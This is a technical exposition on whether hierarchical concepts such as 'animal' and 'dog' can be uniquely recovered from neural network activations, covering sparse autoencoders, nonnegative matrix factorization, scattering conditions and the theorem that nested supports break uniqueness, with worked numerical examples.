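# Identifiability limits on recovering hierarchical concepts from network activations

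## What it means to recover a concept hierarchy

Concept decomposition is a family of methods in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A network turns each input into one long list of numbers per layer, and these methods aim to rewrite those lists as combinations of concepts that a person can name. Many researchers also arrange the concepts in a tree or graph, with "animal" above "dog" and "dog" above "poodle". Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, is the study of whether data could determine such a decomposition even in principle, or whether several different ones would explain the same data equally well. Hierarchies make this question harder because most uniqueness theorems assume that concepts vary separately, but "dog" and "animal" can't, since every dog is an animal.

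### The linear model and its ambiguity

Feed a sentence to a language model and read off one layer. The result is an activation vector x, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Nearly every method in this area assumes that x is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each column dⱼ of the matrix D is an atom, a direction in activation space that represents a proposed concept. The atoms together make up the dictionary. The coefficients z₁, …, zₘ are the code, which gives the amount of each atom in the input. Most coefficients are zero on any given input, and in most methods the rest are positive. If d₁ represents "animal" and d₂ represents "dog", a sentence about an unspecified animal might have the code (1, 0), so that x = d₁, and a sentence about a dog might have the code (1, 1), so that x = d₁ + d₂. A concept's support is the set of inputs on which its coefficient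 is nonzero. In this example, the support of "dog" lies inside the support of "animal".

Whether networks store concepts this way is an open question, and the claim that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, adopt it as a postulate: there exist one well-behaved dictionary D and one sparse code z such that x = Dz exactly for every input. They derive predictions from this postulate but grant that a reader could take the strength of the conclusions as evidence against it.

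Grant the postulate, and fitting the equation still does not determine D. Take any invertible m × m matrix Q. Then

x = Dz = D(QQ⁻¹)z

 = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DQ with the code Q⁻¹z reproduces every activation vector exactly as well as the original pair. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, start their account of uniqueness from this identity. Constraints such as nonnegativity or sparsity help because they rule out most choices of Q. They do not always rule out enough. Choose the Q that keeps d₁ and replaces d₂ with d₁ + d₂. The code of the unspecified animal stays (1, 0), and the code of the dog changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Both codes are still nonnegative and the second has become sparser, but the "animal" atom now stays silent on dogs, a failure that the literature calls absorption.

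Some ambiguity is harmless. Nothing about the network depends on whether "dog" is atom 7 or atom 4,012, or on whether one doubles an atom and halves its coefficient. So a decomposition counts as identifiable when every pair (D̂, ẑ) that satisfies the stated assumptions and reproduces the distribution of the data has the form

D̂ = DΠΛ,  ẑ = Λ⁻¹Πᵀz

where Π is a permutation matrix, which reorders the atoms, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. Fu and colleagues attach their version of this definition to a particular optimization problem, since the same data can have a unique solution under one criterion and many under another. It makes no sense, then, to call a dictionary identifiable without listing the assumptions.

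They also give an example of failure. They list five topics found in 1,683 news articles by latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known uniqueness guarantee, beside five found by a method that has such a guarantee. The second list separates cleanly into the 1998 White House scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. In the first list, words from the scandal appear in several topics. This is one example, and the reader has to judge it by eye. Still, the algebra gives reason to expect this mixing, since each column of DQ is a mixture of true atoms. Such a mixture can look coherent enough for someone to name it.

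### Fit, stability and recovery

Much of the current argument concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct the activation vectors x of a large one. Its encoder computes a sparse code z = σ(W(x − b)), where σ may be ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, or TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. Its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b′, and the columns of D are called atoms. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to minimize the average of ‖x − x̂‖², usually with an added penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the total size of the coefficients when σ is ReLU. The dictionary D normally has many more atoms than x has entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 atoms for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the length of the activation vector.

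No term in that loss refers to the true atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery as an endpoint separate from reconstruction and sparsity. Someone who presents a trained dictionary may be making any of three different claims: that it fits the activations, that other training runs would produce a similar one, or that it matches the true structure.

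Fit is the easiest criterion to check, but it is the weakest evidence that an SAE has recovered the true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known atoms, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some atoms were common and most were rare, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, three of them found only 7–9% of the true atoms, almost all from the most frequent ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

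A fit better than 71% might not have produced the right answer either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of the 200 fits to synthetic data recovered all 256 true atoms. The typical fit had reconstruction error near the floor, but it matched fewer than 4% of the atoms, and its codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error can even mean rejecting the correct one. In the toy model of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with the correct atoms built in reconstructs worse than a trained one whenever the sparsity setting allows fewer active atoms than the data contain, because the trained SAE blends correlated atoms so that fewer need to be active.

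Stability, the agreement of independent training runs, is a more demanding criterion than good fit because it concerns all the solutions that training might reach rather than just one. It is only of interest among runs that also fit the data, since a method that ignored its data and always returned the same dictionary would be perfectly stable. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two formal properties. A model is statistically identifiable when any two minimizers of its expected loss produce the same representation, up to a simple transformation and an error of at most ε. It is structurally identifiable when every minimizer comes within ε of the hidden variables that generated the data. SAEs are often unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different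 Features*, found that only 30% of one large SAE's atoms were shared across seeds. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable atoms reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur.

Recovery implies stability, because if every run lands within ε of the truth after reordering, any two runs lie within 2ε of each other. The converse is false, as the two-atom example shows. Suppose every run returns the atoms "animal" and "animal plus dog". The fit is exact and the runs agree perfectly, but if the network holds a separate "dog" direction, every run is wrong in the same way. Any consistent bias in the training method, such as one toward sparser codes, can produce this kind of agreement.

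The two claims also differ in whether researchers can test them in practice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers can measure run-to-run agreement on a real network but cannot measure recovery without access to the true concepts. They therefore treat stability as a prerequisite. Disagreement between runs is evidence against recovery, but agreement does not establish that recovery has occurred.

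Some researchers doubt that there is a single truth to recover. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) questions whether one privileged latent description of the world exists, and proposes asking only whether a representation preserves the relations that the data can reveal and that hold across environments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives this doubt some experimental support. In its experiments, researchers trained networks on Boolean functions, kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, and found several circuits and several interpretations that fit the same network. One pragmatic response, which that paper mentions, is to accept any explanation that predicts or controls behaviour well enough. This position is coherent and probably right for many engineering purposes, but it gives up the claim that a particular hierarchy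 is the model's own. The theorems partly avoid the dispute because they only address whether the data determine a dictionary of a certain kind, assuming that such a dictionary generated the activations.

### Why infinite data sets the ceiling

Identifiability is a property of the distribution of x, which we could know completely only with unlimited data. A negative result for unlimited data also applies to every method that trains on a finite sample.

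Suppose two genuinely different dictionaries, D and D′, each with its own distribution of codes, both satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of activation vectors x. An algorithm that receives only samples of x has the same output distribution whichever dictionary is the true one. If it returns D with probability p when D is true, it also returns D with probability p when D′ is true, so it correctly returns D′ with probability at most 1 − p. At least one of its two success rates is therefore at most one half. More inputs, a larger SAE or a better optimizer cannot change this. An extra assumption that excludes one of the two dictionaries can, as can a new kind of data on which they differ.

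Positive identifiability theorems establish that the data distribution determines the answer, but training on a finite sample may still miss it. For example, in the simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, all 3,200 atoms were equally frequent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. But BatchTopK, a close relative that shares the sparsity budget across a batch of inputs, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

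### What people mean by a hierarchy

"Animal is the parent of dog" can describe when atoms fire, which directions they point in, what generated the data, or how a method built its levels.

The first reading is the most common in SAE work. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, define a child as a more specific concept within its parent's scope. These relations form a directed acyclic graph, in which a concept may have several parents. From this definition they derive a requirement called activation implication, which says that the parent must be active whenever the child is. For example, an image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis". To estimate how well a pair meets this requirement, one can compute the fraction of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent.

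The geometric reading comes from Park, Choe and colleagues' *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the vector for a specific concept as the vector for the general concept plus a refinement orthogonal to it. In the example on their conference slides, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", under an inner product chosen to suit the model.

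A third approach places the hierarchy in the process that produced the data. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen et al., 2024) treats concepts as hidden discrete variables joined by causal edges. For example, a dog's breed influences its eyes and fur, and these influence the pixels. An edge from parent to child means that the parent variable helps determine the child.

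In the remaining reading, one finds D, then factorizes its columns and calls the result a new level. Peng and colleagues do something close to this when they write the atoms of small SAEs as combinations of atoms from a 131,072-atom SAE. For instance, the atom for words beginning with "ab" in a 2,048-atom dictionary came out as 0.85 times the large dictionary's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom.

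These readings can disagree about the same pair of concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines an atom that fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning". By the activation test, one of its children was an atom for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The pair got a perfect score because the parent also fired on those words, though only weakly and apparently by accident. But the parent atom had little in common with the direction that a linear classifier learned for the political words, which is evidence against the pairing. Another atom, which was active on a fifth of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, qualified as the parent of most of the interpretable atoms.

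Activation implication also conflicts with the causal reading, at least in the form Kong and colleagues give it. Their theorem requires every joint state of the hidden variables to have positive probability. If "animal" and "dog" are binary variables and every dog is an animal, the state "dog but not animal" has probability zero, so the theorem does not apply. Repeated factorization can group things that no taxonomy would. Peng and colleagues found an atom in a 4,096-atom SAE that decomposed into atoms for the Transformers film franchise, electrical transformers, and geometric transformations. Reading this decomposition as a tree would put all three under one parent, though they share little beyond a word. Peng and colleagues interpret the atom as a blend that a small dictionary makes to save space.

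A real hierarchy in the geometry of a network's activations need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet, a database of "is a" relations, appear near each other in text more often. They prove that, under mild conditions, this alone makes the main axes of variation in simple word embeddings separate broad branches first and finer ones later, and they find the same pattern in Gemma 2B. The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality described by Park and colleagues appears practically everywhere, including where no hierarchy exists.

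A short identity from Peng and colleagues shows that the activation and direction readings can come apart even in a perfect linear model. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, then for any λ ≥ 0

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − λd₁)

The right-hand side fits the data equally well with a different "dog" atom. Both coefficients remain nonnegative, and each is nonzero on the same inputs as before. So the data can determine when the parent and child are active without determining the direction of the child's atom. If d₁ and d₂ have a positive inner product, one value of λ makes the new "dog" atom orthogonal to "animal". Orthogonal atoms in a fitted dictionary are therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy, unless another assumption fixes λ.

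## When nonnegative matrix factorization has a unique answer

Fit alone does not determine the dictionary, so uniqueness requires a further assumption. One of the simplest is nonnegativity. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) takes n activation vectors as the columns of a matrix X and seeks a dictionary D and a code matrix Z, with one column per input, such that X = DZ and neither D nor Z has a negative entry. Concepts can then add together but cannot cancel each other. The method became famous in 1999, when Lee and Seung applied it to photographs of faces and obtained atoms that resembled noses, eyes and ears. However, nonnegativity alone is usually not enough to make the factorization unique.

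### Simplices that enclose the data

Suppose we divide each activation vector (a column of X) by its total so that it sums to one. If we rescale the atoms in the same way, the coefficients for each input also sum to one, so each activation vector is a weighted average of the atoms. It therefore lies inside the simplex whose corners are the atoms, which is a triangle for three atoms and a tetrahedron for four. Factorizing X means finding a simplex with m corners that encloses all the data and stays within the region of nonnegative vectors.

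*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) treats this as a problem about nested shapes. The inner shape is the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. The outer shape consists of all nonnegative vectors that sum to one and lie in the subspace that the data span. The simplex of atoms must contain the inner shape and lie inside the outer one, and NMF is unique when exactly one simplex fits. This assumes that m equals the rank of X, so the atoms are linearly independent.

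One of their examples is small enough to work by hand:

```
      0 2 3 1           0 0 1     2 2 0 0
1/4 · 4 2 1 3  =  1/4 · 1 1 0  ·  2 0 1 3
      2 0 1 3           0 1 0     0 2 3 1
      2 4 3 1           1 0 1
```

The left side is X, with four inputs as columns. Its columns sum to two instead of one, which makes no difference. In every column the first two entries sum to one, and so do the last two, so the third entry a and the first entry b determine the whole column. All entries are nonnegative when a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so the outer shape is a square. As points (a, b), the four inputs are at (½, 0), (0, ½), (¼, ¾) and (¾, ¼), and the three atoms are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

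No other triangle works. The first input lies on the bottom edge of the square, so a triangle inside the square can contain it only by having a corner at that input or two corners on the bottom edge, one on each side of it. The same holds for the second input and the left edge. If the triangle has two corners on each of these edges, the edges must share a corner, so the corners are (0, 0), (s, 0) and (0, t). This triangle contains the remaining inputs only if ¼/s + ¾/t ≤ 1 and ¾/s + ¼/t ≤ 1, and since s and t cannot exceed 1, both must equal 1. Every other arrangement of corners misses the third or the fourth input.

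If the last two inputs move inward to (¼, ½) and (½, ¼), the triangle with corners (0, 0), (t, 0) and (0, t) encloses all four inputs for every t from ¾ to 1. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore reproduce the data perfectly. This happens because the data are less spread out, and all the uniqueness conditions for NMF are ways of measuring that spread.

### Inputs that contain a single concept

The most direct way to determine the simplex is to assume that the data include its corners. Donoho and Stodden called this assumption separability. It means that every atom appears alone in at least one input. Specialists in satellite imaging had long relied on the same idea, using "pure pixels" that each cover a single material. Topic modelling swaps the roles of the two factors and requires each topic to have an "anchor word" that no other topic uses.

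Under separability the convex hull of the data is the simplex itself, so recovering the atoms means finding the corners of the data. A simple method, the successive projection algorithm, does this when the coefficients on each input sum to one. It picks the longest activation vector. That vector must be an atom, because

‖x‖ ≤ z₁‖d₁‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖ ≤ the length of the longest atom,

and equality holds only when one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. The algorithm then removes the component along this atom from every data point and picks the longest remainder, and so on until it has m atoms. As Fu and colleagues explain, the method tolerates noise, but an early mistake spreads to later picks.

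Corner-finding returns the right answer under the assumption that the atoms are among the inputs. If the atoms are not required to be inputs, a larger simplex may also fit around a separable data set, so the factorization may not be unique. The exact factorization is unique if both factors are separable, meaning that each atom is among the inputs and also has an entry of x that it alone affects.

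Donoho and Stodden's original theorem had a different second condition. It concerns images built from several parts, each in one of several positions, where all combinations occur and each part in each position has its own pixel. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, found that the theorem needs at least three positions per part, and gave a counterexample with two. They also showed that adding a single entry with the same value on every input is enough to make the factorization non-unique. For example, if each input has exactly one colour and exactly one shape, the colour atoms can account for a share 1 − t of the constant and the shape atoms for a share t, for any t between 0 and 1. Real activations often have a large constant component, so this matters in practice.

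Separability looks like a very strong assumption for language models, because it would require, for each concept, a sentence that activates that concept and nothing else. It fails when one concept implies another, since no input contains "dog" without "animal". In the two-concept example with codes (1, 0) and (1, 1), a corner-finding algorithm returns "animal" and "animal plus dog".

### The sufficiently scattered condition

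A weaker condition allows every input to be a mixture, provided that the mixtures are varied enough. Write cone(Z) for the set of all nonnegative combinations of the observed codes. Separability means that cone(Z) is the entire region of nonnegative vectors. The sufficiently scattered condition only requires it to contain a round cone inside that region:

𝒞 = { v : v₁ + … + vₘ ≥ √(m − 1) ‖v‖ } ⊆ cone(Z)

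The set 𝒞 is a second-order cone whose axis is the direction (1, 1, …, 1), where all atoms are equally active. It is the widest cone around that axis that contains only nonnegative vectors, and it touches each boundary face where one atom is absent and the others are equally active. With three atoms, the cone extends about 35° from its axis, and the pure codes lie at about 55°. With a hundred atoms, these angles are about 6° and 84°, so the gap between this condition and separability grows quickly with the number of atoms.

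With three atoms, codes rescaled to sum to one lie in a triangle, and the condition is that their convex hull contains the triangle's inscribed circle. Six inputs can satisfy this without any atom appearing alone, if each contains two of the three atoms in proportions 70:30 and all six ordered pairs occur. Proportions of 60:40 are too even, because the hull then leaves out part of the circle.

At exactly 2:1, the hull is a regular hexagon that just touches the circle, and the original triangle turned upside down also encloses the hexagon. Pan and Doshi-Velez reproduce an example of this kind from Laurberg and colleagues, with six codes such as (½, 1, 0) and (1, ½, 0) and a dictionary built from the same numbers. Replacing every coefficient c by 1 − c, and every dictionary entry in the same way, swaps full activation and absence but leaves the product DZ unchanged. The sufficiently scattered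 condition excludes such cases by also requiring that no orthogonal matrix Q other than a permutation satisfy cone(Z) ⊆ cone(Q). Any codes that spread slightly beyond 𝒞 on all sides meet this requirement.

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that NMF is unique up to reordering and rescaling if the codes satisfy the condition and the rows of the dictionary, treated as codes, satisfy it too. The idea is that any alternative factorization transforms the codes by some matrix and the dictionary by the inverse of that matrix. If the codes are widely scattered, stretching or turning them makes some coefficient negative. Shrinking them stretches the dictionary, which makes one of its entries negative.

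The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the 4-by-4 example, the circle contains the code (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), but no input gives the first atom more than half the weight, so the codes are not sufficiently scattered. The answer is still unique because of where the zeros are in D.

Checking the condition is hard. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, restate it as an optimization problem: maximize ‖v‖ over all vectors v whose entries sum to one and whose inner product with every observed code is nonnegative. The condition holds if the maximum is 1 and only the coordinate vectors attain it. Maximizing a convex function over a polytope is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Their solver still handles up to a few dozen atoms and a few thousand inputs. With at most 10 atoms and ten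 times as many inputs, runs took 6.3 seconds or less on average.

Two checks that need less computation can show that the condition fails. Every atom must be absent from at least m − 1 inputs, and the equal mixture of any m − 1 atoms must be a nonnegative combination of observed codes, which linear programming can test. Passing the first check is weak evidence that the condition holds. Fu and colleagues report that random codes with m − 1 randomly placed zeros per atom almost always satisfy the full condition, but the zeros in a hierarchy are far from random, since "dog" is absent from every input that lacks "animal". Even random codes can fail when there are few inputs. Gillis and Luce generated random codes with one active atom each and five times as many inputs as atoms, and some of the matrices failed because one atom was never active.

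Researchers can apply the test to a factorization they have found without knowing the true one. If X = DZ exactly and both factors pass, no other nonnegative factorization with that many atoms exists. But the two factors seldom both pass. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, expects sparse codes to be scattered enough in typical applications, but not the dictionary, whose atoms are often dense.

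### Choosing the smallest simplex

If several simplices fit and the atoms have no useful zeros, one can prefer the smallest. Craig proposed this for satellite images in 1994, and two groups proved in 2015 that it works. The method, minimum-volume NMF, solves

minimize det(DᵀD) subject to X = DZ, Z ≥ 0, and coefficients that sum to one on each input.

The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the shape with corners at the atoms and the origin. If the codes are sufficiently scattered and the atoms are linearly independent, the minimizer is the true dictionary up to reordering. The atoms can be dense and can have negative entries.

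The sum-to-one constraint is awkward because we have no reason to expect a sentence's concept coefficients to satisfy it. Dividing each activation vector by its total enforces the constraint only if the atoms are nonnegative. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) instead requires each atom's coefficients to sum to one across all inputs. This loses no generality, since one can always divide an atom's coefficients by their sum and multiply the atom by the same number.

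Their proof is short. Any other candidate has codes BZ and dictionary DB⁻¹ for some invertible matrix B. Let bᵢ be a row of B. The new coefficients are nonnegative, so bᵢ has a nonnegative inner product with every code, and hence with every vector in the round cone 𝒞. This forces ‖bᵢ‖ to be at most the sum of the entries of bᵢ, and the new constraint makes that sum equal to one. Every row of B therefore has length at most one, and by Hadamard's inequality |det B| ≤ 1. The determinant for the new dictionary is

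det(DᵀD) / (det B)² ≥ det(DᵀD),

with equality only if B is a permutation. So every genuinely different candidate has a larger determinant than the truth.

One can also maximize the volume of the codes, measured by det(ZZᵀ). When the fit is exact, this is equivalent to minimizing det(DᵀD), and *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses the equivalence to obtain uniqueness under the same condition. With noise, the two criteria are no longer equivalent, and Vu Thanh finds that maximizing the volume of the codes pushes them towards sparsity.

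Choosing the dictionary with the smallest volume is an assumption, and it is guaranteed to recover the true dictionary only when the codes are scattered. If they aren't, the criterion still returns a dictionary, but it can be the wrong one, because a simplex smaller than the true one may also contain the data.

Until recently the theory also required a perfect fit, which no real activations provide. The sufficiently scattered condition is in fact too weak for noisy data: for any noise level, however small, there are data sets that satisfy it and on which the minimum-volume answer is far from the truth. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, obtain a guarantee by widening the cone that the codes must cover:

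The cone 𝒞ₚ = { v ≥ 0 : v₁ + … + vₘ ≥ p‖v‖ } lies inside cone(Z), where m > 2 and 1 ≤ p < √(m − 1).

At p = 1 this condition is separability, and as p approaches √(m − 1) it approaches the original condition. Let ε be the largest distance between an activation vector and its noiseless version. If ε is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε when p is close to 1. The theorem's upper limit on ε shrinks to zero as p approaches √(m − 1).

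This answers a question that had been open for a decade, but the result tolerates very little noise when the dictionary is large. The noise bound contains a factor of 1/m^(9/2), which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a thousand atoms, and the terms that depend on p can raise the bound by at most a factor of a thousand. The bound is also proportional to the smallest singular value of D, which is close to zero when two atoms are nearly parallel, as a parent and child might be. The method probably does much better in practice, since these are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, but they provide no usable guarantee for a dictionary of that size.

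### When only some atoms are unique

A researcher checking whether a network has a "dog" direction may not care if the atom for "Tuesday" is ambiguous. Gillis and Rajkó therefore ask when a single atom is identifiable, meaning that it appears, up to scale, in every exact factorization with m atoms. This question matters especially for hierarchies, because NMF cannot be fully unique when one concept's support contains another's.

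Their basic theorem has two conditions for an atom dₖ:

- At least one input contains dₖ and no other atom.
- Among the entries of x where dₖ is zero, the other m − 1 atoms are still linearly independent.

Geometrically, the two conditions put a data point at a corner of the outer shape. Any simplex between the inner and outer shapes must contain that point, so it must have a corner there. Algebraically, the input that equals dₖ is zero on certain entries. Nonnegative terms can't cancel, so only atoms that are also zero on those entries can contribute to it. By the second condition, any factorization needs m − 1 atoms that are nonzero somewhere on those entries. Only one atom is left to account for the input, so it must be dₖ.

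Whether the second condition holds can depend on a single entry. In one example, the three inputs (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2) are each their own atom. The first is zero on the last two entries, where the others are (2, 1) and (2, 2). These two pairs are linearly independent, so the first atom is identifiable. If we delete the fifth entry from all three inputs, the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) reproduce the data just as well. The first input is then the sum of the first two atoms, and its own direction is no longer in the dictionary.

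Once one atom is shown to be unique, Gillis and Rajkó test the rest by discarding the inputs that might contain it and applying the theorem to the smaller problem. They also have a variant for atoms that do not lie at a corner of the outer shape. They factorized a collection of 9,394 documents with every number of topics from 1 to 100, and their test certified every factorization as unique. However, the certificate applies to the product DZ, which only approximates the document matrix because that matrix has rank at least 800. No other dictionary of the same size reproduces that product, but a different approximation of similar quality could have quite different topics.

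### Signed activations and semi-NMF

Some layers of a network end in a ReLU, so their outputs are nonnegative and NMF applies to them directly, as researchers have done with image classifiers. But the atoms that make up a nonnegative output can have negative entries. For example, "dog" might lower a neuron that "animal" raises while the total stays above zero, and NMF cannot represent this. NMF also fits badly with the idea that a child equals its parent plus an orthogonal refinement. Two nonnegative vectors are orthogonal under the ordinary inner product only if no entry is nonzero in both, so the refinement would have to use entirely different neurons from the parent.

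A transformer's residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, contains both positive and negative values. The natural variant of NMF is therefore semi-NMF, in which the codes are nonnegative and the atoms can have any sign. Sparse autoencoders with ReLU codes have the same sign constraints.

Without the nonnegativity constraint on D, the factorization is not unique. For any invertible matrix B with no negative entries, replacing Z with BZ and D with DB⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. The new codes are still nonnegative, and the new dictionary is allowed because its entries can have any sign. Requiring the coefficients to sum to one on each input doesn't restore uniqueness. Vu Thanh gives an explicit family of alternatives that move every atom outward from the centre of the simplex and every code towards the uniform mixture. With two atoms, for example, d₁ can become 1.5d₁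 − 0.5d₂ and d₂ can become 1.5d₂ − 0.5d₁. An input that was purely d₁ then has the code (0.75, 0.25), and the fit is still exact. Moving the atoms far enough would eventually make some entry of D negative, which semi-NMF allows but NMF does not.

Fit is even less informative in semi-NMF than in NMF. Gillis (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the error of the best semi-NMF with m atoms is no larger than that of the best unconstrained factorization with m − 1. Requiring nonnegative codes therefore reduces accuracy by no more than removing one atom would, so a good fit is little evidence that the true codes are nonnegative. He also showed that finding the best fit is NP-hard even with one atom, and that sometimes no best fit exists.

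Adding a criterion such as minimum volume makes the factorization unique again. Barbarino and colleagues note that their version of minimum-volume NMF is a form of semi-NMF, since it never uses the sign of the atoms. The constraint from the 2017 proof makes minimum-volume NMF usable on activations that cannot be normalized.

A second criterion is to choose the solution that minimizes the squared size of the activities and weights. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) applies this criterion to an autoencoder with linear layers plus constant offsets, whose hidden activities must be nonnegative and whose reconstruction must be perfect. It derives the first necessary and sufficient condition, for this kind of factorization, for each active hidden unit to encode a single source, up to a constant shift. Because the condition is necessary, the optimal autoencoder mixes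 concepts whenever the condition fails.

When the atoms are orthogonal, the condition requires the joint distribution of the sources to be rectangular enough that its convex hull contains a certain set computed from the data. A parent and child leave one corner of the rectangle empty, since the child never occurs without the parent. Whether this violates the condition depends on the distribution. When the atoms are not orthogonal, their inner products matter as well. The penalty on the weights favours similar encodings for sources with aligned atoms, which can make the optimum mix concepts it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The same pattern of activations could thus be decomposable in one layer and not in another, depending only on the angle between the atoms for "animal" and "dog".

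The recovery theorems for both criteria require linearly independent atoms, so the dictionary cannot have more atoms than x has entries. Sparse autoencoders normally have far more atoms than that, so these theorems do not apply to them.

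## Why a child concept nested in its parent breaks uniqueness

Hierarchies break uniqueness even in small dictionaries with linearly independent atoms. If "dog" is active only on inputs where "animal" is active, the pair violates a necessary condition for a unique NMF, and more data of the same kind cannot restore uniqueness. Extra criteria such as sparsity or minimum volume can still select one dictionary, but "animal" tends to be inactive on dogs in that dictionary.

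### The support-containment theorem

In a unique exact NMF, no concept's support contains another's. Gillis and Rajkó give a short proof of this result, which several authors have discovered independently. Let p and c be the atoms of a parent and a child, and let the rows a and b hold their coefficients on all inputs. Suppose a is positive wherever b is. Then we can subtract a small multiple of b from a without making any entry negative, and compensate by adding the same multiple of p to c:

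pa + cb = p(a − tb) + (c + tp)b

Everything on the right is still nonnegative, and the product is the same for every input. But c + tp points in a different direction from c, so the new dictionary is not a reordering or rescaling of the old one. t can be as large as the smallest ratio of the parent's coefficient to the child's on any of the child's inputs.

Activation implication is this kind of containment, since the child's support lies inside the parent's. A single nested pair therefore prevents full uniqueness, regardless of the dictionary's size or the other concepts in it. It follows that if an exact NMF is unique, no concept in it is the parent of another in the activation sense.

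The identity from Peng and colleagues makes the same substitution in reverse, subtracting the parent's direction from the child's atom. NMF allows this only as long as the child's atom has no negative entries, while semi-NMF allows any amount to be subtracted.

With two atoms, the factorization is unique if and only if each concept is active somewhere without the other and each atom has a nonzero entry where the other has a zero. With three or more atoms, avoiding containment is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

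The theorem concerns NMF without any further criterion, so it leaves open whether minimum-volume NMF could recover a nested pair. The guarantee for that method requires sufficiently scattered codes, however, and a nested pair never has them. Separability is already out of reach, and the weaker condition fails at a specific point. The round cone 𝒞 touches the face where the parent's coefficient is zero at the code

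v = (0, 1/(m − 1), …, 1/(m − 1)),

with the parent listed first. The condition requires v to be a nonnegative combination of observed codes. Nonnegative numbers can't cancel, so this combination can only use codes in which the parent is zero. In those codes the child is zero too, by activation implication, so the combination has a zero where v has 1/(m − 1).

The codes of a deep taxonomy can be arbitrarily sparse and still not be scattered enough, because a nested child is never active where its parent is zero. Vu Thanh's expectation that sparse codes will be scattered enough therefore does not carry over to hierarchies.

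### Three inputs with infinitely many factorizations

A small example shows what the data determine and what they leave open. Let p = (1, 0, 0) represent "animal", c₁ = (0, 1, 0) "dog" and c₂ = (0, 0, 1) "cat". The data consist of an unspecified animal, a dog and a cat, with activation vectors p, p + c₁ and p + c₂. For any t between 0 and 1,

p + c₁ = (1 − t)p + (c₁ + tp)

p + c₂ = (1 − t)p + (c₂ + tp)

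so the atoms p, c₁ + tp and c₂ + tp fit all three inputs exactly.

| t | Atoms | Code of the dog input | Active coefficients, all inputs | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p, c₁, c₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| ½ | p, c₁ + ½p, c₂ + ½p | (½, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | p, c₁ + p, c₂ + p | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

At t = 0 the code is nested, with "animal" and "dog" both active on a dog. At t = 1 it shows absorption.

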